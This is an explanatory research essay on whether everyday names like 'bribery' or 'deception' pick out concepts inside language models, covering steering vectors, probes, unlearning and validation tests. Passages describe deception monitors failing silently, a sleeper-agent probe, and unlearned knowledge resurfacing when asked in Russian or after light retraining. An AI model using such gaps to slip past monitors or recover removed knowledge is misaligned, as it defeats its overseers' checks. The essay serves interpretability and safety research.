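# Does a concept's everyday name pick out the concept inside a model?

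## Background: words, activations and concepts in a model

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Researchers who want to read or change what a model has learned usually start from an ordinary word or name, such as "Harry Potter" in one well-known case. Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, retrained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, aiming to remove the content of J. K. Rowling's novels and keep everything else. When asked in English "Who is Harry Potter?", the retrained model answered that he "is a British actor, writer, and director". Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, asked the same model the question in Russian. It answered, in Russian, that he is a fictional character from Rowling's novels, and it also identified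 Dumbledore and Snape.

Those replies are only examples. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* by translating a set of test prompts into Russian and Spanish. The retrained model still did worse on them than the original, but only part of the forgetting had carried over. Did the retraining change the information stored in the model about the books, or mainly the model's responses to the English words the researchers used to look for it?

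The *label word* is the everyday name used to choose the texts, tokens or features for an intervention. The *latent concept* is whatever inside the model encodes information about the thing, or makes the model's behaviour depend on it, whichever words are used. A *word-anchored intervention* is any change or measurement whose target was chosen using a label word. The question is whether the label word picks out the latent concept.

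### From text to activations

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, pieces from a fixed list that may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The split depends on spelling and even on spacing, so the same name can become different tokens. Llama 2 tokenizes "Harry" in two ways, depending on whether a space comes before it, a difference that Eldan and Russinovich had to allow for. The Cyrillic spelling of the name gives different tokens again.

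The model then converts each token into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a lookup in a table that has one row for every token in the model's vocabulary. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the table has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers each. The row for "bank" is the same whether the sentence is about a river or a loan, so it is the best candidate for something in the model that corresponds to the word alone.

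The list next passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. In each layer an attention block fetches information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block then transforms what has collected at each position. Neither block overwrites the list. Both add to it:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention's addition + feed-forward's addition

The running total is the *residual stream*, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. Its content at one layer, for one token, is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary and uses those scores to select the next token.

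These additions let an activation carry information about more than the word it started from. In "she rowed to the bank", the activation at "bank" gains information from "rowed" as it passes through the layers, so it grows different from the activation at "bank" in a sentence about a mortgage. The activation at a closing full stop can carry the tone of the whole sentence, even though no token names that tone. Researchers therefore often use the activation at the last token to represent an entire text.

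*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. "Financial institution" is one such unit, and the word "bank" only sometimes expresses it. Under this definition, a concept need not have a human name, since a model may draw distinctions that people have no words for. An everyday name is therefore not guaranteed to have exactly one counterpart inside a model.

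### Why a concept may correspond to a direction

Imagine a model whose activations hold only three numbers. The first happens to rise with anger in the text, the second with exclamation marks, the third with talk of money. Four texts give these activations:

| Text | Anger | Exclamation marks | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm letter about the rent | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Angry letter about the rent | 4 | 1 | 6 |
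| Calm remark about football | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Angry remark about football | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The two angry texts lie far apart, but each differs from its calm counterpart by the same step, (3, 0, 0). Anger therefore corresponds to this step rather than to a single point in the space. A step that is the same from any starting point is called a *direction*. We can find it by subtracting the mean activation on the calm texts, (1, 1, 3), from the mean on the angry texts, (4, 1, 3). The subtraction cancels the effect of money, because both sets contain the same mixture of topics. The result is called a *concept vector*.

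Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two uses for such a direction, measurement and intervention. Measurement means shrinking the vector to length 1, multiplying it with an activation number by number, and adding up the products. The angry rent letter scores 4 and the calm one scores 1. Intervention means adding the vector to an activation. This moves the calm football remark from (1, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 0), the position of the angry one.

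If the angry texts instead come from a forum where everybody shouts, their mean is (4, 5, 3). The calm mean is still (1, 1, 3), so the difference is (3, 4, 0). Scaled to length 1, this becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0), which gives more weight to exclamation marks than to anger. An alarm set halfway between the two means, at a score of 3.9, would go off for a cheerful "We won!!!" at (1, 5, 0), which scores 4.6. It would miss the angry rent letter, which has almost no exclamation marks and scores 3.2. The vector is still labelled "anger", and the label would look right if the vector were tested only on the forum's own texts.

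Real models are harder to read than this. Nobody has labelled the 4,096 numbers, and a concept's direction in the residual stream may involve all of them. Models also seem to represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the directions overlap. An activation with three numbers, for example, has room for only three directions at right angles to each other. A fourth must overlap with at least one of them, so moving the activation along the fourth also moves it along any direction it overlaps with.

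The idea that concepts are directions goes back to older word-embedding models, in which arithmetic on words gave sensible results, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". How far the idea extends is open to dispute. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, that models encode some features approximately as directions, from a strong form, that they encode all or nearly all features this way. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and a growing list of counterexamples to the strong one, and they treat the idea as a useful approximation. They also caution against assuming that a direction captures everything its name covers. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more or less inclined to refuse requests, but other structures may also contribute to refusal, and nobody may have looked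 for them.

### Where the label word comes in

*Steering* means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes, in order to change its output. People use the label word earlier, when they decide which texts count as being about anger and which do not. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that the two sets of texts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the subtraction that produces the vector keeps all these differences.

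A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. A researcher supplies the concept's name as a label, for example by marking some texts "evaluation" and others "not evaluation", and the probe learns whatever separates the two groups. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the label, but not that the model uses that information.

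*Unlearning* changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, usually by training it further. Researchers use the label word to choose the texts to forget and sometimes individual terms within them. For Harry Potter, those terms were names and expressions unique to the books.

*Concept erasure* here means editing an image generator so that it no longer produces a named object, person or style. An image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written prompt by removing noise step by step. The label word is often the prompt itself. For example, an engineer types a painter's name and alters the generator until that name produces some other kind of picture.

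### Four ways a name can miss

An edit aimed at a concept's name may change only the model's use of that word. For example, a model edited against "gluten" might never write the term but still list the flours that a person with coeliac disease should avoid. Eldan and Russinovich recognised that replacing the embedding of "Harry" with that of "Jon" would change the name but keep the story, so they targeted the links between Harry and things like magic or Hogwarts. Steering can have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues made one vector by subtracting the embeddings of two words, and another from lists of clues that contained neither word. On sentences that called for the target word, the first vector scored about a third as high as the second.

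A concept's name can pick out a feature that often accompanies the concept, such as a format, a tone or a topic. For example, a probe for "medical advice" trained on clinic leaflets flags a soup recipe because both use numbered steps. The shouting forum was another example. Karlekar and colleagues give this as one of two reasons why a direction that works in one context fails in another. The feature occurs with the concept in the training texts but may not occur with it elsewhere.

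**The vector captures only part of the concept.** A steering vector for "deception" made from outright lies has no effect on a sales pitch that misleads even though every sentence in it is true. The other reason Karlekar and colleagues give is that a model may encode one concept differently in different contexts, so a vector made from one context captures only that version. A vector can also miss part of a concept's structure. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found that concept vectors for mathematical ideas reflect how closely two ideas are related, but not which of them includes the other. Such vectors might reflect that squares and rectangles are closely related, but not that every square is a rectangle.

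An edit can close one route to a concept and leave others open. Suppose an edited model fails at "Who founded the firm?" but still fills in the founder's name in a crossword. The knowledge is intact, and only one kind of question no longer retrieves it. This is a risk with neural networks because they can hold the same information in more than one place. Barez and colleagues warn that if removing information from the activations leaves the behaviour unchanged, the model may still depend on that information through a redundant copy or another pathway.

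A single intervention can fail in several of these ways at once, and it is rarely possible to tell which from one surprising answer. In the case of the Russian replies about Harry Potter, if the retraining affected only the English names, adding Russian names to the list might fix the problem. But if the retraining blocked only one way of asking, the next failure may appear in English, and a longer list of names wouldn't help.

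### What depends on the fit

Monitoring is the most immediate use. A developer might run a probe for "deception" on a deployed model and take a lack of detections as a good sign. That is reasonable only if the probe tracks deception in the forms it will take in deployment, and it can stop doing so without warning, which Barez and colleagues call silent failure. A steering vector that no longer works raises no error, and a monitor that no longer tracks its concept flags fewer cases.

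A probe built from an everyday description of a concept can work surprisingly well. Barez and colleagues describe a probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues for "sleeper agents", models with a harmful behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off. The researchers found the probe's direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to a few generic prompts, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. None of the prompts contained the trigger, yet the probe ranked a triggered input above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. That separation is excellent if the probe is to serve as an alarm, but it makes the result much weaker evidence that the probe had found the model's concept of danger.

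Relying on such luck is riskier with safety edits. A developer who removes knowledge of a weapon from a model and then publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, cannot withdraw them. If the edit worked only for the usual vocabulary, people may still be able to extract the knowledge by asking in other terms or retraining the model a little.

Some claims are stated as plain fact, such as that a model "represents honesty" along some direction or contains no mechanism for deceit. People choose the names in such claims, and more than one description may fit the same measurements. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and phrase the finding to match. Others can check the claim "We found no deception circuit among the components we scored highest," whereas saying "The model has no deception circuit" requires assuming that the search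 covered everything and that "deception" was the right name to search under.

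## Deciding what would show that a word has reached the concept

Suppose a bank wants its model to flag bribery. An engineer builds a vector from emails that contain the word "bribe" and finds that it separates them well from other emails. The vector could do this whether it detects bribery or only the word. To find out which, the engineer needs to test it on cases where the two would give different results, and should write down the expected results beforehand, because almost any outcome can be interpreted as success afterwards.

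### Five predictions to make in advance

*Invariance* means that the result stays the same when the wording, format or language changes but the concept does not. A bribery detector should give an English email and its Spanish translation the same score. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, write the condition as an equation:

f(t(x)) = f(x), for every t in T

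Here x is a text that expresses the concept, f(x) is the model's representation of it, and T is a set of changes that leave the concept intact, such as translation. In practice, representations satisfy the equation only approximately, so a researcher has to decide how much difference to accept. Invariance is also weak evidence by itself, because a detector that gives every text the same score satisfies the equation exactly.

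*Coverage* means that the intervention catches instances nobody has named, such as an envelope of cash left under a restaurant inspector's menu. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives encouraging but partial evidence. Its features came from isolated words, yet in running text they ranked tokens that belonged to a concept above other tokens 82 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When a word had two senses, the feature scored it higher in the matching context in 69 to 83 per cent of cases. Features found from isolated words can therefore follow meaning to some extent. But running text contains much of a concept's usual vocabulary, so the engineer also needs to test cases like the envelope.

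A detector that flags every payment would catch the envelope too. *Specificity* means that the intervention spares related concepts, here tips, gifts and consultancy fees. High accuracy can't establish this, as Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a little arithmetic. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. Compare two possible "service" scores:

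score A = T

score B = T + 0.5 × N

Under score B, reviews that praise the service get 1 or 1.5 and the rest get 0 or 0.5. A cut-off at 0.75 separates the two groups without error, just as it does for score A. But rewriting the sentence about the food changes only score B.

Klein tried such rewrites on real probes, trained on reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. The effect was much smaller when food and service varied independently in the training data. Two AI judges accepted only 41 per cent of the food rewrites as clean, so the exact figures come from a selected set. The method can also test only the related concepts that somebody thought to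 name.

A steering vector or edit is specific to a concept if it has few side effects on others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) measured how well several methods changed one concept into another, and how often the same change spoiled correct answers about a third concept. On Llama 3.1 8B, the method with the fewest side effects spoiled only 6 per cent of those answers, but it scored just 0.16 on the intended change. The most effective method scored 0.56 and spoiled 21 per cent. The two measures need to be read together, because an edit can look specific only because it is weak.

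*Causal use* means that changing the vector changes the model's behaviour in the predicted way. If the engineer subtracts the bribery vector, the model should become less likely to object to the envelope. Subtracting any large enough vector will change the output somehow, so the proper comparison is with a random vector of the same length.

Information can be easy to read from a model even when changing it has no visible effect. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied the direction that separates closely related output languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. Fifty learned features accounted for more than 90 per cent of that direction. Yet when they copied in an activation from a run that was writing the other language, the output switched in only 6 to 7 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 3 per cent without the change. They altered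 only one token at one layer, and caution that the signal may act elsewhere. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) separates the effect of a small push into the three factors in its title, so a weak effect can have more than one cause for this reason too. A strong effect also needs careful interpretation, because a vector that makes a model write about bribes may differ from the one it uses to recognise them.

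*Persistence* applies to removals and means that the knowledge stays gone when people ask in another way or retrain the model. If the knowledge comes back, the removal failed. If it doesn't, an untried method might still recover it, and the methods already tried may have failed only because the model now does worse at everything.

### How the criteria can come apart

A vector can do very well on one of these tests and badly on another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a clear case of this with relations between words, such as "antonym" and "synonym". Each prompt gives a few solved examples and leaves the last one open, as in "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?". They used seven relations in three formats (open questions in English, open questions in French, and multiple choice in English), with 50 prompts for each combination, or 1,050 in all. They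 tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

Opiełka and colleagues looked for the relation in the models' *attention heads*. Each attention block has many heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. The researchers ranked the heads by two scores.

One score measures causal effect:

1. Run the model on intact prompts and record the head's average output.
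2. Break the relation in the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?", and note the probability of the right answer, "dirty".
3. Run the broken prompt again with the head's output replaced by the recorded average.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the new one, and average the difference over all prompts.

For example, if the probability of "dirty" rises from 5 to 12 per cent, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Adding up the outputs of the highest-scoring heads gives a *function vector*.

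The other score measures whether a head's output depends on the relation more than on the format:

1. Record the head's output for every prompt.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of outputs, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Make a second table with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a relation, whatever their format, and a 0 for every other pair.
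4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables.

A head scores highly if its outputs are similar for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt, but not for an antonym prompt and a synonym prompt in the same format. Opiełka and colleagues call the sum of the high-scoring heads' outputs a "concept vector". We call it the *format-invariant vector*, because "concept vector" was introduced earlier as a difference between two mean activations.

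The two scores ranked almost entirely different heads highest. The top five had no head in common in any of the four models, and the top twenty shared at most four. The top hundred shared only six in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. In that model, function vectors from the same format were nearly identical, with a mean similarity of 0.90, while those for the same relation in open-ended and multiple-choice formats were nearly orthogonal. Format-invariant vectors grouped mainly by relation but kept some trace of the format, with a mean similarity of 0.55 within a format.

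Opiełka and colleagues tested each vector by mixing antonym examples with English-to-French translations in one prompt, then using the vector to try to steer the model towards antonyms. Before steering, the large Llama model favoured the French translation for the query "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

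| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Format-invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), the beginnings of French words for sweet | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Over the full set of prompts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and format-invariant vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French words almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so they seem to carry a general signal for "foreign language". Adding a format-invariant vector from English prompts to a Spanish prompt raised the probability of the Spanish antonym.

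The format-invariant vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they could strengthen a task already under way but not start one. Patching outputs from one format into another still selected function-vector heads and never a format-invariant one. Format-invariant heads do affect accuracy, however. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) removed heads from 17 models that were completing abstract patterns such as AAABAAA → B. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing the same number of heads at random. For format-invariant heads, the extra loss peaked at 20.7 points.

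The antonym experiments show that the choice of test can decide which part of a model a researcher finds. A vector selected only for causal effect may be tied to multiple-choice questions, and one selected only for invariance may barely steer the model. The experiments did not test a label word, because none of their prompts contained the word "antonym".

### Moving a concept from one language to another

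Experiments that transplant activations between languages give good evidence that models can store a concept separately from its format or language, though function vectors might suggest otherwise. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts that each contained five translated words and a sixth to translate. In one prompt, the model had to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and in another, the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They replaced the activations at the French word with those at the German word, from a chosen layer up to the last.

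If the copying began anywhere in the first half of the layers, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", so the concept came from the copied activations and the language from the receiving prompt. In a related test, Dumas and colleagues copied only a single activation at the end of the prompt. At layers 12 to 16, this produced the Italian word for "lemon", so the language had moved without the concept. Both results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts.

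The activation might still represent either a book independently of language or the German word *Buch*, which the model then translates into Chinese. To separate these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" from five prompts with different language pairs. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word, while averaging five prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain. If each activation were specific to its language, the model should not have been able to use the average across different pairs. The result held in other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and a model could also write a definition of the concept from the averaged activation.

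One of the five input languages, Chinese, was also the language of the answer. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this overlap by leaving both languages of the receiving prompt out of the average. They also used more concepts (398) and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had looked at its first token. For most language pairs, the small multilingual model EuroLLM did at least as well with the transplanted average as when translating normally, even early in training.

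Körner and colleagues also read the answers and found that some of the improvement had little to do with better translation. The French *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and averaging over several languages removed the second meaning. The gain from averaging is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems. The stronger part of the result is that the model can use the average at all.

A transplant also needs a control to test what information the copied activation carries. Qian and Scherrer took reading questions that a model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, and copied the activation at the word "Answer:" from the successful run into the failing one. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy after the transplant rose from 0.22 at one layer to 0.71 at the next. Copying an activation from a different question gave 0.26, about the same as guessing among four options. The transplant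 therefore carried something specific to the question, but that may have been only the letter of the right option, since the altered run gave the same answer as the successful one 80 per cent of the time.

Shared representations might also result from training one model on many languages at once. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, tested this with small models that had each learned a single language. They used translated sentences to find one rotation that maps the English model's activations onto the German model's, then used it to transplant the English activations for country names into German prompts about capitals. In 85 per cent of 870 cases, the capital of the transplanted country became more likely. The figure was 98 per cent for transplants within the German model and about 50 per cent for random activations. Any rise in probability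 counted, however small, so the German model did not necessarily name the new capital.

Models therefore have some representations that do not depend on one language's words, at least for simple nouns and well-known facts. Dumas and colleagues used words for things that are easy to picture, and Körner and colleagues used only nouns. It is much less certain that models have such representations for "deception" or "evaluation", the names that matter most for safety.

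### When there may be no single thing to find

The bank's model might handle cash in envelopes, padded invoices and well-timed political donations in unrelated ways, even though we call them all bribery. If so, it would be a mistake to ask whether "bribery" has reached *the* concept, because the model would have no single concept of bribery.

A 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues gives some evidence for this worry. They searched Llama 3.1 70B for a representation of "next", using the same similarity score that had worked for "antonym". Some prompts asked for the next item in a familiar list, such as Monday → Tuesday, and others for the item after a star in a row of letters or words. The representations grouped by list, or by whether the items were letters or words, and showed no stable grouping for "next". The search covered only one kind of pattern in attention heads, so a representation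 of "next" could exist in some other form.

Even a concept that a model clearly represents may have no unique location. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) used short biographies to look for gender in BERT, an older language model. They compared two standard methods, logistic regression and LEACE (which is designed for erasure), each of which returns a small set of directions. Gender was equally easy to read from either set. But a classifier could still recover much of the gender information after they removed the logistic regression directions, and almost none after they removed the LEACE directions. Someone who had used only logistic regression might have mistaken its directions for the only ones that encode gender.

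This objection rules out some conclusions, but the tests are still useful. Even if a latent concept consists of several parts, they can show whether a vector works on the cases its user expects to meet, and whether anything about the concept can still be read from the model after an edit. A bank whose detector misses political donations has a problem whether the detector overlooked part of one representation or the model represents donations separately.

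To choose a remedy, the engineer can build a vector from each kind of bribery and test it on the others. If the vectors work on the other kinds, a more varied set of examples should produce one good detector. If each works only on its own kind, the bank is better off with several detectors under narrower names, such as "cash bribes". This second result wouldn't prove that the model lacks a general concept of bribery, since another method might find one, but it would be a good reason not to rely on the general name.

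| Criterion | Test | Result that would count against the name |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Reword, reformat and translate the same cases | The result follows the wording, format or language |
| Coverage | Use cases that never mention the label word | The intervention misses them |
| Specificity | Change a related concept and keep the target fixed | The score moves, or an edit spoils answers about the related concept |
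| Causal use | Add or subtract the vector, and compare with a random direction of the same length | Behaviour does not change as predicted, or the random direction works as well |
| Persistence | After a removal, ask in other ways and retrain on data without the target facts | The knowledge comes back |

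## Building a steering vector from a word and checking what went into it

The bank's engineer needs a vector before running any of these tests. The usual way to get one is the subtraction from the anger example, known as a *difference of means*:

v = (mean activation on texts with the concept) − (mean activation on comparison texts)

To steer, the engineer adds a multiple of v at a chosen layer:

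new activation = old activation + λ × v

λ sets the strength, and a negative λ steers the model away from the concept. Published strengths are hard to compare because some researchers report them as multiples of v and others as fractions of an activation's typical length.

The label word enters only through the choice of texts, and the unwanted differences that come with that choice depend on the recipe.

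### What else differs in three common recipes

The quickest way to build a steering vector is to use the word in a single prompt. The engineer enters "Tell me about bribery", records the activation at the last token, and subtracts the mean activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bribery". *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a close variant on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It contrasted a request to talk about cats with a request to talk about anything, and did the same for eight other words. It used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, instead of a plain mean.

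In this recipe, the prompt and its baseline differ in the label word, including its spelling, its length in tokens and whichever of its senses the prompt brings out. If the baseline is "anything", they also differ in that only one has a definite subject. Using other words as the baseline removes that difference, but some words still have much more written about them than others. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that this affects the vectors. The paper made vectors from 500 words for Google's Gemma 3 27B. The direction along which they varied most, which accounted for 18.4 per cent of their variance, nearly matched one that favours the tokens "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. It did not correspond to any of the 500 subjects. A vector labelled "justice" may therefore include a good deal about how definite the model's information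 on justice is.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked their vectors by steering, and the "cat" vector made the model talk about cats. But a vector that only made the word "cat" more likely might also pass this check. They then added each vector while the model processed the start of a conversation, removed it, and asked the model which of nine concepts had been added. With the most favourable prompt, predictions read from a late layer were right 99.9 per cent of the time for "programming" and 89 per cent for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Making a model talk about a concept is therefore a limited test of a vector.

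*Contrast pairs* are two texts that are identical except for the answer at the end. Researchers take a question with two answer options, append the letter of one option, and record the activation at that letter, then do the same with the other letter. One question in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The positive text ends with the letter for the 10 dollars, and the negative text with the letter for the 100. Averaging the differences between the two activations over a few hundred such questions gives a vector for "myopic" choices, although the word "myopic" need not appear in any of them. The two texts also differ in the letter itself, or in "Yes" and "No" in question sets with those answers. The name "myopic" can also be too specific, since someone might take the 10 dollars because they doubt that the 100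 will ever arrive.

The third recipe starts from many generated texts. For example, researchers ask a model for stories about desperate characters and label each story "desperate". These stories cover more of the ways people express a concept than a multiple-choice answer does. But they differ from the comparison stories in vocabulary, plot, pace and the writing model's clichés. Using the same list of topics for every label removes the average effect of topic, but not these differences.

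The choice of comparison texts affects the vector in every recipe. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes how Tagliabue and colleagues built a "pain" direction from sentences about painful situations. Its cosine similarity with the fear direction was 0.12 when the comparison sentences included fear and other negative emotions, and 0.58 when the comparison was a neutral baseline. The label and the pain sentences were the same both times, but the first vector separates pain from other kinds of distress, while the second includes much of what they share.

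### How a formatting difference gets in

Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first is 3 for an impatient answer and 1 for a patient one. The second is 4 if the answer is the letter B and 0 if it is A.

If the impatient option is always B, each contrast pair gives

(3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4)

and the vector contains more of the letter than of impatience. If the impatient option is always A, each pair gives

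(3, 0) − (1, 4) = (2, −4)

With equal numbers of both kinds, the letters cancel and the mean is (2, 0).

We now add each vector once to the activation on a new question. We assume that each unit of the first number moves the model one point towards the impatient option, and each unit of the second moves it one point towards B.

| Training pairs with the impatient option at B | Vector | Effect on impatience when that option is B | Effect when it is A |
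|---|---|---|---|
| All | (2, 4) | +6 | −2 |
| Three quarters | (2, 2) | +4 | 0 |
| Half | (2, 0) | +2 | +2 |

All three vectors have the same average effect, +2, on a test set with equal numbers of A and B. A researcher who reports only the average can't tell them apart, even though the first vector makes the model more patient on half the questions. If the test questions also have the impatient option at B, the worst vector appears three times as effective as the best one.

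Balancing removes a difference only if somebody has noticed it. The same precaution applies to the paired texts used to train a probe.

### Vectors that steer the wrong way

The wrong-way effect in the table also occurs in real models. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) built vectors from contrast pairs for 40 sets of questions, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to risk. It used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both now old. For each question, it varied λ from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose. In several sets, the preference fell as λ increased for almost half the questions.

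Tan and colleagues balanced the letters and the "Yes" and "No" answers in their training pairs, but the vectors still worked better when the target answer had a particular letter or word. Steering worked better towards B in a set about accepting changes to one's goals, and towards A in a set about self-awareness. "Yes" was usually easier to steer towards than "No".

The toy example assumes that a unit of impatience has the same effect whichever letter carries it. In a real model, a vector's effect can depend on the letter even when the training pairs are balanced. The answer format accounted for much of the variation between questions in some question sets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues raise the possibility that a behaviour with a single name is several separate behaviours in the model, like the cash and the political donations in the bribery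 example.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that had worked without these instructions usually still worked, though less well on average. Sets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour and the questions chosen to represent it, and less from quirks of one model.

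### Seven prompt formats, seven directions

If a name picked out one direction, different ways of eliciting the behaviour should produce roughly the same vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions and the same Llama 2 chat model. They varied whether the prompt already contained the answer letter, whether it began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. This gave seven usable combinations.

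Averaged over all the question sets, every format moved the model in the intended direction, but on about a third of the questions the model still moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between sets. No format was clearly the best on average, yet vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost a right angle) to 0.86.

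Chance can't explain the spread, because two vectors from the same format had a similarity above 0.99 with 200 to 500 training examples. Part of the spread comes from whether the prompt already contains the answer letter. If it does, the activation helps to produce whatever follows the letter, usually a closing bracket, rather than the answer itself. But even among the formats that contained the letter, similarities were as low as 0.25.

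*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, also compares the effects question by question. Sets that steered well with one format generally steered well with the others. The effects on individual questions were much less consistent across formats, and the format with only worked examples often helped on questions where another did harm. Two vectors can therefore have the same label and similar average scores but work on different inputs, so "the steering vector for myopia" is an incomplete description without the format.

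### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two useful predictors that a builder can compute before steering. The first is how well the training pairs agree, measured as the average cosine similarity between v and the difference between each pair's two activations. In the toy example, each difference in the balanced set has a similarity of only 0.45 with the final vector (2, 0), because the letter makes up most of each difference. Question sets with higher agreement had larger steering effects, and fewer cases moved the wrong way.

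The other predictor is how well v separates the two groups of activations. Score each activation along v, as in the anger example, and compute

d′ = (distance between the two group means) ÷ (typical spread within a group)

A high d′ means that the groups hardly overlap. In the six question sets that were easiest to steer, between 9.5 and 22.5 per cent of questions went the wrong way, compared with around half in the six hardest.

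Both predictors can be misleading. Adding the same instructions to every training pair raised the agreement between pairs so much that ten pairs were usually enough for a stable vector, but that vector steered no better. A likely reason is that every difference now included the same contrast between two instructions, so some of the agreement came from the wording. Agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours within one format, but not for choosing the format.

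High classifier accuracy also doesn't guarantee that steering along v will work. For one question set that was hard to steer, a trained classifier found another direction that separated the two groups almost completely, but the groups overlapped heavily along v.

### Anthropic's emotion vectors

The strongest evidence that vectors built from everyday names can work comes from a study that Anthropic published in April 2026. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and built a vector for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

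1. For every emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, which makes 1,200 stories about a character who feels that emotion.
2. The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged these results over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.
4. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions of variation there (enough to cover half the variance), and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

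Step 3 cancels the average effect of topic and whatever all emotional stories have in common. Step 4 is called *projecting out*. If neutral texts in the toy example varied only in the second number, projecting that direction out of (2, 4) would leave (2, 0), the same result as balancing the pairs. Projecting out can remove differences that nobody thought to balance, but it also removes any part of the concept that lies along the removed directions. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also held without this step.

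The story instructions in the study's appendix forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and asked for the emotion to come through in actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. Yet the "desperate" vector built from these stories raises the probability of the token "desperate", along with "urgent" and "bankrupt".

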